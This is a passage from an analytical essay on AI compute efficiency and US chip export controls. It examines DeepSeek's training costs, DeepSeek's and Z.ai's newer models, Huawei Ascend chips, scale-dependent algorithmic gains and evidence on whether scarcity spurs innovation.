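The number of chips still mattered with these methods. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could connect 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" held the cluster to just over 2,000. With eight times the chips, DeepSeek could have used the same methods for a training run about eight times as large in the same two months.

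### What the $5.6 million leaves out

The widely cited $5.576 million cost of training DeepSeek-V3 is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figure excludes earlier research and experiments, so Amodei's essay compares it with the cost of one training run at an American company, not with a company's whole budget.

Parts of the missing sum can be estimated. In one experiment on a single technique, DeepSeek tested 8-bit training on a model about the size of V2, with roughly a trillion tokens. By the formula above, one such run takes about 4 percent of the computation used to train V3, and the comparison needs two runs, one with 8-bit training and one without.

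Buying equipment costs far more than renting it for two months. Zhao and colleagues estimate that their type of network costs about $4,390 per connected chip. For 2,048 chips, the network alone would cost about $9 million, which is more than the whole reported training cost. Amodei's figures put the value of the company's whole stock of chips at about $1 billion.

V3's post-training, the work that turns a pretrained model into a usable assistant, took 5,000 chip-hours, or about $10,000. This cost looks small partly because post-training used the outputs of a reasoning model from the R1 series, and the total excludes the cost of developing that model.

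The $5.6 million is still a fair figure for repeating the final run once someone knows exactly what to do. Investors who took it in January 2025 as the cost for a newcomer to match DeepSeek misread it.

### Did V3 beat the trend?

Amodei concluded that V3 was on the trend at best because he expected an eightfold saving, with fourfold from a year of progress and twofold from V3's lower quality. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million. V3 was exactly on the trend if Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost that much, and behind it if Sonnet cost less. Amodei's "a few $10M's" most naturally means $20 million to $40 million, which supports his conclusion, but it could also include $50 million, which would put V3 slightly ahead of the trend.

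Every number here is open to dispute. DeepSeek's report calls V3 comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ahead of them in mathematics and competitive programming but behind in English factual knowledge and, compared with Sonnet, in software engineering. Dropping the allowance for quality or assuming a twofold yearly trend cuts the expected saving to fourfold, in which case V3 beat the trend if Sonnet cost more than about $22 million. Making both changes cuts the expected saving to twofold, and V3 was then clearly ahead of the trend. The figure for Sonnet's cost comes from the head of Anthropic, without a breakdown to show that it covers the same items as DeepSeek's figure.

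The choice of Sonnet as the baseline matters even more. Llama 3.1 405B came out only five months before V3, but V3 used 11.5 times less compute. Over five months, the expected saving would be 1.8 times at a fourfold yearly rate, 2.6 times at Epoch AI's tenfold rate, and 5.5 times at MIRI's highest rate, 60-fold. Compared with Llama, V3 was therefore far ahead of all three trends.

However, Llama was probably a poor guide to the best methods of its time. In DeepSeek's own tests, Alibaba's dense Qwen2.5 72B beat it on MMLU-Pro (58.3 to 52.8) and MATH (54.4 to 49.0) with about a sixth of the computation per token. Qwen was much worse at predicting unseen text, so its scores may partly reflect training data rich in exam-style problems. But mixtures of experts had been in the research literature since at least 2017, and a developer that used one would have avoided most of the computation Llama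 required.

V3 was most likely near the trend and perhaps somewhat ahead of it, which fits the modest and uncertain advantage that Mertens and colleagues estimated for DeepSeek. A tenfold private lead is plausible only if the best American labs were still training models as wastefully as Meta did, and neither the Llama comparison nor DeepSeek's reports provide evidence of that.

### DeepSeek V4 and V4.1

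DeepSeek continued in the same direction in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describe three models, which the table below compares with V3. The last column uses the same formula as before, which omits attention, so its figures are approximate.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
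| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

DeepSeek's models show both effects of efficiency. V4-Flash shows the access effect. After pretraining, it beat V3.2, a later model the same size as V3, on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks with about a third of the active parameters. V4-Pro shows the performance effect, since DeepSeek combined better methods with about three times V3's compute to build its strongest model so far. V4.1-Flash then roughly matched V4-Pro's pretrained version with less than half the operations. All these comparisons come from DeepSeek's own tests. V4-Pro, the largest of the four, took only about a quarter of the compute that Meta used for Llama in 2024.

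Small models fall further behind large ones on some tasks than on others. V4-Flash scored 88.7 on MMLU, close to V4-Pro's 90.1, but on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, it scored 30.1 to V4-Pro's 55.2. A model with fewer parameters can store fewer facts. DeepSeek also concedes that V4.1-Flash trails much larger models on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge.

This generation saves the most on long inputs. V4 alternates between two kinds of attention. One merges the cache entries of every four tokens into one and uses only the most relevant merged entries. The other merges the entries of every 128 tokens into one and uses all the merged entries. With an input of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as much computation per new token as V3.2 and 10 percent as much cache.

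V4.1-Flash goes further by sharing cache entries between layers and storing them as 4-bit numbers. Its main cache takes 890 bytes per token, about one-eightieth of V3's. A million tokens fit in less than one gigabyte, whereas V3 would need 70 gigabytes for them, nearly all the memory of an H800.

V4.1-Flash also uses less computation to read a token than to write one. Most of the input passes through only the first half of its 40 layers, so reading a token activates 8 billion parameters and writing one activates 16 billion. This suits AI agents, programs that work through long tasks and read far more (files, web pages, the results of earlier steps) than they write. Requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens in a two-hour sample of DeepSeek's live traffic on December 1, 2026, according to Faisal (2026) in *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950*. Reading such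 an input with V3's 37 billion active parameters would take more than four times as much computation, even before counting the savings on attention. The computation needed to finish a task falls by as much only if the new model doesn't need more tokens.

### GLM-5.4

Z.ai, another Chinese developer, announced GLM-5.4 on November 23, 2026. The model has 750 billion parameters, and the company says it is as intelligent as models with two to three trillion. Taken at face value, that looks like a threefold or fourfold gain in efficiency.

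GLM-5.4 runs a block of its middle layers twice for each token, reusing the same parameters, and the second pass refines the result of the first (Maier 2026, *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*). This gives the model the depth of a larger network without having to store one, but each pass through the block takes as much calculation as it would with fresh parameters. Z.ai argues that long programming projects and chains of reasoning need extra calculation per token more than extra stored knowledge. V4-Flash's results fit that argument, since it did well at reasoning and poorly at recalling facts.

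The evidence for the size comparison is thin. Maier found no benchmark scores for GLM-5.4 itself in the announcement. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026) noted in *GLM-5.4* that Z.ai had not yet released the weights, so outsiders could use the model but not examine it. Total parameter count is also a poor measure for a mixture-of-experts model, because it reflects how much memory the model needs, not how much computation it does.

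Z.ai's plans suggest that it does not regard looping as a replacement for size. On its model page for the predecessor, *GLM-5*, Z.ai calls scaling "still one of the most important ways" to improve, and reports an increase from 355 billion parameters and 23 trillion training tokens to 744 billion and 28.5 trillion. The next model, GLM-5.5, is due in December 2026 with about three trillion parameters, four times the current base, according to 吕 (2026), in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*. If a model with 750 billion parameters could fully match one with three trillion, Z.ai would have little reason to build the larger model.

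### Moving to Huawei chips

The techniques so far get more out of a limited supply of American chips. Labs can also ease the shortage by using Chinese chips, chiefly Huawei's Ascend line. DeepSeek has largely shown that this works for serving users. It designed V4's software to overlap data transfer with calculation even more finely than V3's, and tested the method on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. General inference ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with strong software without the method. In early December 2026, DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve V4.1-Flash on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek says that the system already handles large volumes of real traffic on the Ascend 950 and that users typically wait 277 milliseconds for the first token.

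*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes the two companies' relationship as an exchange. DeepSeek cannot buy all the compute it needs, and Huawei has no leading AI lab of its own where it can prove its chips. In return for compute, DeepSeek supplies demanding models and the engineers to adapt them to Huawei's chips.

In June 2026, Chinese chipmakers were succeeding at inference but still struggling with the more complex process of training, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026). That month, a team led by Huawei reported post-training DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. The Shenzhen city government made the announcement, according to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). The team adjusted all the model's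 parameters, which made this a serious technical test, but post-training can be a very small part of the work of training a model. For DeepSeek's V3, it took 0.2 percent of the chip-hours.

Chips used only to serve users can still help with training by freeing other chips for it. *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (中财网, 2026) summarizes brokers' forecasts that Chinese labs will serve users on Huawei's Ascend chips and so free their Nvidia chips for developing new models. Heim and Huang estimate that 60 to 80 percent of AI companies' compute goes to serving users. At that share, a lab that moved all its serving from Nvidia to Huawei chips would have roughly 2.5 to 5 times as much Nvidia compute for everything else. That is an upper limit, because it assumes that Huawei can supply enough chips and that the lab's Nvidia chips suit training.

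DeepSeek apparently wants to go beyond this division of labor. According to a report by The Information, relayed in 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026), in September 2026 DeepSeek was training a model with two trillion parameters, planning one with eight trillion, and intending to rely on Chinese chips, especially Ascend, for future training. Shan and Patel expect Huawei's hardware and software to be DeepSeek's main platform by 2028, or even 2027.

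## Whether efficiency gains favour labs with more chips

The formula E = A × C assumes that a method multiplies every lab's compute by the same factor. Some methods do work like that, but others pay off only in big training runs, and a few help most when compute is scarce. To allow for this, replace A with a function m(C), the multiplier that a method gives a lab training with C units of compute:

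E = m(C) × C

When two labs use the same method, the ratio between them becomes

E₁ / E₂ = [m(C₁) / m(C₂)] × (C₁ / C₂)

The table is based on the earlier example of two labs with 80 and 10 units of compute. Both adopt a method that makes the small lab four times as efficient, and only the large lab's efficiency gain varies.

| How the multiplier behaves | Small lab's effective compute | Large lab's effective compute | Ratio |
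|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4 × 10 = 40 | 4 × 80 = 320 | 8 to 1 |
| Rises with scale | 4 × 10 = 40 | 8 × 80 = 640 | 16 to 1 |
| Falls with scale | 4 × 10 = 40 | 2 × 80 = 160 | 4 to 1 |

A gain is scale-dependent if its multiplier rises or falls with compute. In an extreme case, the method helps only the small lab, and the ratio drops to 2 to 1, as it did when the small lab had a fourfold gain to itself. A method that everyone knows can therefore have the same effect as a secret one if only one lab has the right amount of compute to benefit from it.

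### Why the known improvements fall short

Interest in scale-dependent gains grew after researchers failed to reconcile their figures for algorithmic progress. In 2024 Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models. They estimated that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, doubling efficiency about every eight months. The model assumed that efficiency depended only on the date, so that all labs had equally good methods at any given time. Ho has since written in Epoch AI's newsletter that this assumption is "clearly false", and that correcting for it could make the estimated rate of progress up to nine times slower.

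There is also a simpler reason to doubt Ho's current best guess of tenfold progress a year. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, so at that rate its methods should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two models share much of their design.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes experiments to find the missing gains. Researchers led by Hans Gundlach at MIT took a small modern language model of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one improvement at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements had small effects. A newer activation function, the simple formula applied to each unit's output, cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. A newer way of encoding each token's position cut it by a factor of 1.44, and moving a step that keeps the network's internal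 numbers in a steady range cut it by a factor of 1.87. The choice of learning-rate schedule made almost no difference.

Multiplying the individual gains from four changes made since 2017 gives 3.55, but together the changes gave a multiplier of only 1.33. The researchers suggest that the parts of a design suit one another, so putting one old part into a modern model does more harm than that part did in models of its time. Small multipliers like those Amodei describes may therefore combine to much less than their product.

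Together, all the tested changes since 2012 improved efficiency 7.9-fold at this scale. Multiplying this by estimates from other research for mixtures of experts (2-fold), better data (3-fold) and better ways of dividing text into tokens (1.6-fold) gives a total of about 76-fold. Ho's figure is nearly 300 times larger.

### From LSTMs to Transformers

The explanation in *On the Origin* is that the biggest gains hardly appear in small models. Until 2017 the usual language model was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. The Transformer, which replaced it, relies on attention instead. Gundlach's team trained LSTMs of 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million, and fitted a curve to each family's best results:

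Transformer: L = 86.2 × C^(−0.093) + 1.9

LSTM: L = 39.7 × C^(−0.067) + 1.9

L is loss, C is the number of operations used in training, and 1.9 is the floor. Because the exponents differ, ten times as much compute removes about 19 percent of a Transformer's avoidable loss but only 14 percent of an LSTM's, so the Transformer's advantage grows as compute increases. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reduce avoidable loss to 3.4, and 29 times less to reduce it to 2.5.

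Setting the two formulas equal shows that the LSTM compute needed to match a Transformer is proportional to the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093 / 0.067, or about 1.39. If the labs with 80 and 10 units both switch to Transformers, the large lab's multiplier is about 2.2 times the small lab's, and the ratio of their effective compute, measured in LSTM terms, rises from 8:1 to about 18:1. The performance gap grows less. The small lab's avoidable loss is 1.15 times the large lab's if both train LSTMs and 1.21 times if both train Transformers.

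A second scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute better between model size and training text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended putting most of any increase in compute into the model. Under their formula, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about five times as large but use only twice as much text. In 2022 a DeepMind team showed that the two should grow about equally, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model that demonstrated it. Following the 2020 formula does little harm in small runs, but the imbalance between model size and text gets worse as compute grows.

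Gundlach's team then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers multiplies efficiency by 352, the better balance of model and text by 3.7, and everything else by about 2.6, for a total of 3,360. Because these gains multiply, the researchers compare them logarithmically, so that a hundredfold gain counts as twice a tenfold one. Measured this way, the two scale-dependent changes (the switch to Transformers and the better balance) account for 88 percent of the progress. Better data or untested innovations might explain why Ho's figure of 22,000 is still 6.5 times larger.

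The total of 3,360 depends heavily on extrapolation. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ operations, so the curves extend more than 10,000-fold beyond the measurements. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent moves the total to between 485 and 35,860, even if the curve still passes through its measured value at 10¹⁶ operations. Without that restriction, the range is 17 to 2.16 million. The conclusion that most of the gain is scale-dependent still holds under these changes, but the total itself is little more than an illustration. The calculation for Chinchilla scaling also assumes that developers had been following the 2020 advice, and nobody knows whether that is true for most models.

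*On the Origin* concludes that larger developers gain more from algorithms. At 10¹⁶ operations, it estimates the gain since 2012 at perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement Moore's law would give over a decade. But 10¹⁶ operations is a tiny experiment. DeepSeek used 3.3 × 10²⁴ to train V3, about 250 times more than even the 2023 reference point. Every lab in the dispute over export controls is enormous by the standards of this research, so the relevant comparison is between labs whose compute differs by perhaps a factor of ten. Over that range, even the most scale-dependent change on record gives the larger lab only about a twofold advantage.

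### Why the baseline matters

The Transformer example shows that a rate of progress means little without a stated baseline method. Suppose a developer trains a larger mixture-of-experts Transformer each year, using more compute but the same methods. Its efficiency appears to grow by about 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage over them grows with compute. Compared with dense Transformers, its efficiency doesn't grow at all, if mixture of experts is always worth the twofold gain that Gundlach's team assumed.

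This complicates the yearly trends that observers use to judge labs such as DeepSeek. Part of a measured trend may come from growth in compute, and a lab whose compute stays fixed would not get that part. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), using figures from an earlier version of the MIT work, estimates that efficiency doubled about every seven months for developers who kept up with the growth in compute, but about every 13 months for one who stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. Even the slower rate came almost entirely from the one-time switch to Transformers.

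The choice of baseline also limits what the LSTM result can show about export controls, because Chinese and American labs all use Transformers already. The steeper curve means that a shortage of compute reduces performance more than it would have in 2016, but the switch to Transformers won't widen the gap again. Efficiency gains would keep favouring labs with more chips only if researchers kept finding methods that work best at scale.

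### Sorting methods by scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tried to sort existing methods in this way. They call a method compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it does little or even harm at low compute but a great deal at high compute. Drawing mainly on published results, they classed four methods as compute-dependent:

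- the Transformer, with a multiplier of 20 to 50;
- mixture of experts, at 7 to 11;
- sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, at about 5 to 7;
- multi-query attention, which shrinks the key-value cache by sharing keys and values among all the attention heads. It is worth about 1 in training but makes a model much faster to run.

The compute-independent group contained three methods: layer normalization, which keeps a network's internal numbers in a steady range; rotary position encoding; and FlashAttention, which rearranges the attention calculation to move less data inside the chip. Their multipliers were much smaller, at 1.7 or below.

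The team then tested most of these methods on small versions of GPT-2. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), written by a member of the team, describes a model of about 165 million parameters. The three compute-independent methods together gave a gain of about 3.5 times on that model. The revised paper instead reports two models, of about 50 million and 110 million parameters, each trained for 50,000 steps. The multipliers were as follows.

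| Method | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The last two methods reduced training efficiency in the smaller model but hardly at all in the larger one, as the classification predicts. The improvement between the two models may have been greater than the table shows, because in the larger model both methods reached a lower loss than the baseline within the same number of steps. By the paper's definition, that should give a multiplier of at least 1.

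The combined gain from the compute-independent methods fell by nearly half when the model roughly doubled in size, which suggests that they favour small models. Two model sizes trained for a fixed number of steps aren't enough to establish a trend, especially since fully training GPT-2 takes about 600,000 steps. But the 3.5-fold gain comes from the smaller of two very small models, so it is a poor guide to what a compute-constrained lab could gain from these methods.

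Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware controls cannot stop all progress, because some methods work at any scale. Josephson emphasizes the methods that depend on compute, and estimates that they account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain. On the logarithmic scale used in *On the Origin*, the multipliers in the Sanderson team's classification put that share at 86 to 89 percent, close to the MIT result. This agreement is limited evidence, because the Transformer dominates both calculations.

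### Mixture of experts

Neither team tested mixture of experts, the method most relevant to DeepSeek. *On the Origin* gives it a constant multiplier of 2, based on earlier comparisons. The upper estimate of 11 in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* comes from comparing the chip-hours for V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, so it also reflects every other difference between the two models.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide much better evidence in *Towards Greater Leverage*. They work at Ant Group, a Chinese company subject to the chip controls. They trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and measured how many times more compute a dense model needed to match each mixture of experts. This multiplier rose as the share of experts in use fell, and also rose with compute. From runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ operations, they predicted a multiplier of more than 7 at 10²². To test this, they trained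 a mixture of experts with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture of experts did slightly better with about a seventh of the computation.

That model uses 3.4 percent of its experts for each token, and V3 uses 3.5 percent. At this level, the formula in *Towards Greater Leverage* implies that ten times as much compute raises the multiplier by about a quarter. Switching from dense models to mixtures of experts would therefore widen the ratio between the labs with 80 and 10 units from 8 to 1 to about 10 to 1. This gives the larger lab a small advantage, but the constrained lab still receives most of the gain. DeepSeek could build its strategy on a scale-dependent method because its runs were large enough to benefit.

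The rate of increase is uncertain. Forethought cites another study that estimates a multiplier of 20 with only 10²⁰ operations. All these figures cover only calculation, not the extra memory and communication between chips, which tend to favor a lab with unrestricted hardware.

### Gains that shrink as runs grow

Other methods seem to lose value at scale, though apparent losses can come from how researchers test them. An optimizer is the rule a training program uses to adjust a model's parameters in response to errors. Most developers have used one called AdamW, and researchers have claimed that several newer optimizers are up to twice as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned AdamW and ten others with equal care. The best alternatives were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times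 as fast for models with 1.2 billion. If that decline continued in larger models, the largest labs would gain nothing from the newer optimizers.

Three months later, Qiu, Chen and colleagues got a different result in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025). They derived rules for how each optimizer's settings should change as a model grows. The speedup stayed near 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when they followed these rules, but quickly disappeared when they used the wrong ones. Small errors matter because loss falls so slowly as compute rises that a 2 percent difference in loss can correspond to a 40 percent difference in estimated compute.

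The same problem could affect the comparison of LSTMs and Transformers. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach's team tuned the learning rate separately for each family and got a Transformer exponent close to other published values, but they acknowledge that better settings might improve how LSTMs scale. Some of the apparent growth in the Transformer's advantage could therefore come from poor tuning that hurts LSTMs more as they get larger.

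Data filtering is a stronger candidate for a gain that shrinks as training runs grow. Developers usually discard most of the text they collect from the web and train on what looks best. This works for a small run, which can't use all the text anyway, but a large run uses up the selected text and has to repeat it. One widely used filtered collection keeps about 1 percent of its source and contains 3.8 trillion tokens, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used to train V3.

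Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on filtered and unfiltered versions of random samples from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. For the smallest sample, unfiltered text gave the worst results at low compute and the best at high compute, provided the model had at least 330 million parameters. Large models even learned something from pages whose words the researchers had shuffled.

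For the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on unfiltered text could overtake training on text from a standard filter at about 10³⁰ operations. That is 300,000 times the compute used for V3, so filtering should remain worthwhile for any current lab. But the multiplier from filtering may start to fall well before it reaches 1, which would narrow the gap between large and small labs.

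### Is most of the progress in the data?

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data explains much of the measured progress. Developers moved from raw web text to carefully processed, often synthetic text that targeted the skills they wanted, and they spent heavily on it. If he is right, the debate about model designs has focused on the smaller source of progress. Millidge thinks 2022 to 2024 was largely a period of scaling, and that changes to the models themselves, including DeepSeek's latent attention, have begun to matter more since.

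*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han (2026), tested the idea directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building a model and one published collection of text. They trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text gave a multiplier of 12.0 over the period, and better model recipes gave 3.7.

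Those two gains would come to 44-fold if they multiplied, but measured together they came to 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Patel and Han consider the gains largely independent because adding the two effects explains 88 percent of the variation in test scores. Measured in compute, though, the gains evidently overlap substantially, much as the MIT team's model improvements did.

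The result also depends on the test. One collection, which includes patents, legal opinions and scientific papers, did worse than the 2019 text, probably because the benchmarks favour ordinary English prose. Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. Much of it made large training runs possible by preventing them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. An experiment confined to small runs captures almost none of that benefit.

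Better data is a plausible cause of two trends that scale-dependence cannot explain. Epoch AI points out that models improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute. The compute needed for a fixed capability also falls in recent estimates that compare Transformers with other Transformers, so the switch from LSTMs cannot be responsible.

This is mostly good news for a constrained lab, because text is just as useful on slower chips. The lab can download a better published collection, train on whatever hardware it has, and get at least as large a multiplier as a rival with more compute. Patel and Han expect the gains they measured to matter less for larger models, which can also learn from mediocre text. Their largest run used about 300,000 times less compute than V3, so their result is not good evidence that a lab of DeepSeek's size would gain 12-fold from the same text.

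The advantage is also less secure for the kinds of data that Patel and Han left out. Labs now pay experts to write material and build practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. Chip controls do not stop a Chinese company from doing the same. However, a lab needs chips to generate synthetic text. DeepSeek also did not start with a lead in data, since lower data efficiency was part of the fourfold disadvantage its founder described.

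### Reinforcement learning

Patel and Han attribute much of the progress of the past two years to reinforcement learning, which none of these pretraining experiments covers. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study how performance rises with compute during reinforcement learning. They found that performance follows an S-shaped curve and levels off at a ceiling. Many details of the training recipe, such as the order in which the model sees problems, mainly affect how quickly performance approaches the ceiling. Other choices change the ceiling, and larger models have higher ceilings.

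No single multiplier describes the gain from a method that raises the performance ceiling. The method may save little or no compute well below the old ceiling, but it can reach performance above that ceiling, which the old method could not do with any amount of compute. A lab whose chips only allow performance well below the old ceiling therefore gains little, while a lab with enough chips to reach the old ceiling can train a better model than was previously possible.

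Very small models also gain little from reinforcement learning, because they solve too few problems for training to have successes to reinforce. Forethought thinks these methods probably depend strongly on scale, but knows of no study that measures how their multiplier varies with compute.

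## Whether chip scarcity helps or hinders the discovery of better methods

A better method lets a lab do more with its chips, but finding one usually takes chips too. Researchers train models with and without a proposed change, and keep the few changes that work. A chip shortage therefore gives a lab more reason to save compute but lets it run fewer experiments to learn how. The claim that export controls have backfired holds only if the stronger motive matters more than the lost experiments.

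### The theory of induced innovation

John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to the others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. High wages, for instance, encourage labor-saving machines. Economists call this induced innovation, and it is the theory behind the slogan that scarcity fosters innovation, which Brookings applied to DeepSeek.

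An export control can give a lab a stronger incentive to save compute than an ordinary price rise. A lab that can buy chips freely will pay engineers to save compute only while that costs less than buying more chips. A constrained lab may be unable to buy more at any reasonable price, so it has reason to pursue savings that other labs would ignore.

Hicks's theory predicts the direction of invention, but the dispute over export controls is also about how much invention occurs. Daron Acemoglu showed in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2010) that scarce labor encourages new technology if the technology makes an additional worker less valuable, and discourages it if the technology makes an additional worker more valuable. With chips in place of workers, whether scarcity encourages innovation depends on how one measures a model's performance. The table shows what the two labs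 in the earlier example, with 80 and 10 units of compute, each gain from the same fourfold improvement in efficiency.

| Measure | Large lab's gain | Small lab's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 steps | 0.19 fewer | 0.27 fewer |
| Tasks solved, on Amodei's curve | 12 points | 12 points |
| Longest task at even odds | 17 steps longer | 12 steps longer |

If labs care about error rates, the lab with fewer chips gains more from a better method, so scarcity strengthens the incentive to search for one. If they compete on the length of task a model can finish, the lab with more chips gains more. The theory allows either answer, so the question is empirical.

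### The comparison with Toyota

Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic have made the most detailed case that the controls forced Chinese labs to become efficient. They spent a week visiting 14 Chinese AI and robotics companies, and their essay appeared in Chinese as Huxiu's *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026). It compares the labs to Toyota, which developed its production system when steel was very expensive and capital was scarce. Toyota improved the quality of its cars and reduced its costs to a level Detroit could not match. The essay compares American AI labs, which have plenty of chips and little reason to economize, to Detroit.

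Azhar and Petrovic estimate that at the end of 2025 Chinese labs had about as much compute for training as American labs had in mid-2023. By a standard scaling law, Chinese models should have been at least two years behind, but they were only six to eight months behind. Azhar and Petrovic conclude that Chinese labs get four to seven times as much from each unit of compute as the scaling law predicts.

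That scaling law assumes constant efficiency, but every leading lab's efficiency changed. At Amodei's fourfold yearly rate, ordinary progress would have made any lab 32 times as efficient between mid-2023 and the end of 2025. At his team's older estimate of 1.68-fold a year, the gain would still have been almost fourfold. A four- to sevenfold gain over a fixed scaling law is therefore weak evidence that Chinese labs are more efficient than American ones, and even weaker evidence that scarcity made them more efficient.

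The essay also attributes efficiency to fierce competition among many Chinese companies, very long working hours, and a habit of publishing methods that rivals then adopt. All of these could exist without export controls. Every Chinese lab that Azhar and Petrovic visited complained of too little compute, which meant fewer experiments and smaller models.

This complaint points to a weakness in the analogy. Toyota could presumably try a new way of organizing an assembly line without using much extra steel, but an AI lab has to train models to test a new training method, so its experiments also use scarce chips.

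### How firms respond to export controls

The strongest evidence that controls can increase innovation comes from an earlier American rule. In 2007 the United States restricted sales to China of certain products with both civilian and military uses. The government had planned to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported any of the restricted products before 2007 with firms that had imported only the dropped ones, and measured how the difference between the two groups changed after the rule. This difference-in-differences design removes permanent differences between firms. They also adjusted for local conditions in each county and year.

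The affected firms' imports of the restricted products from the United States fell by 89.5 percent relative to the comparison group, and suppliers in other countries did not fill the gap. The affected firms' spending on research and development rose by 49.1 percent, their patent applications by 41.3 percent and their number of active inventors by 30.4 percent. The increases appeared quickly and grew over time. Chinese companies that had supplied these firms with the restricted products filed more than four times as many patents related to those products.

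These results support Hicks's mechanism, and Liu and colleagues reached similar conclusions using other statistical methods. But a patent count doesn't show whether the firms recovered what they had lost. The products were also mostly goods such as electrical machinery and parts. A firm that loses access to an imported part can usually continue its research with other equipment, whereas a shortage of AI chips affects the research directly.

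The effect also seems to vary between restrictions. Some estimates suggest that Chinese firms filed fewer and weaker patents after they were added to the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that American companies may not sell controlled goods to without a license. Others suggest that controlled firms filed more patents, but of lower quality.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted AI papers on ways to save compute or memory, such as compressing models and speeding up inference. They found that China's output rose relative to America's after the October 2022 export controls. However, they compared the number of these papers, not their share of all AI papers, and Chinese AI research as a whole was growing rapidly. The data also include only three quarters before the controls, too few to establish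 an earlier trend.

Jin and colleagues also examined activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Around the time of four American policy announcements, programmers in China made an average of 0.143 more copies per week of each language-model project, compared with 0.012 more in the United States. The team inferred the programmers' country from the time of day, which is a crude method. One of the four announcements was the CHIPS and Science Act, which mainly subsidized American chipmaking. Copying an open project shows interest in using it, but is weak evidence of who discovers better methods. Jin and colleagues present their findings as associations, which don't show that the controls caused Chinese labs to invent more.

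### DeepSeek's chips and American incentives

Scarcity could have produced DeepSeek's methods only if the company was short of chips, or expected to be, when it developed them. Amodei denies that the controls were the main cause of those methods. In a passage of his essay quoted in DatacenterDynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions*, he says much of DeepSeek's stock consisted of chips that were still legal, chips that arrived before a ban, and some that were "very likely to have been smuggled".

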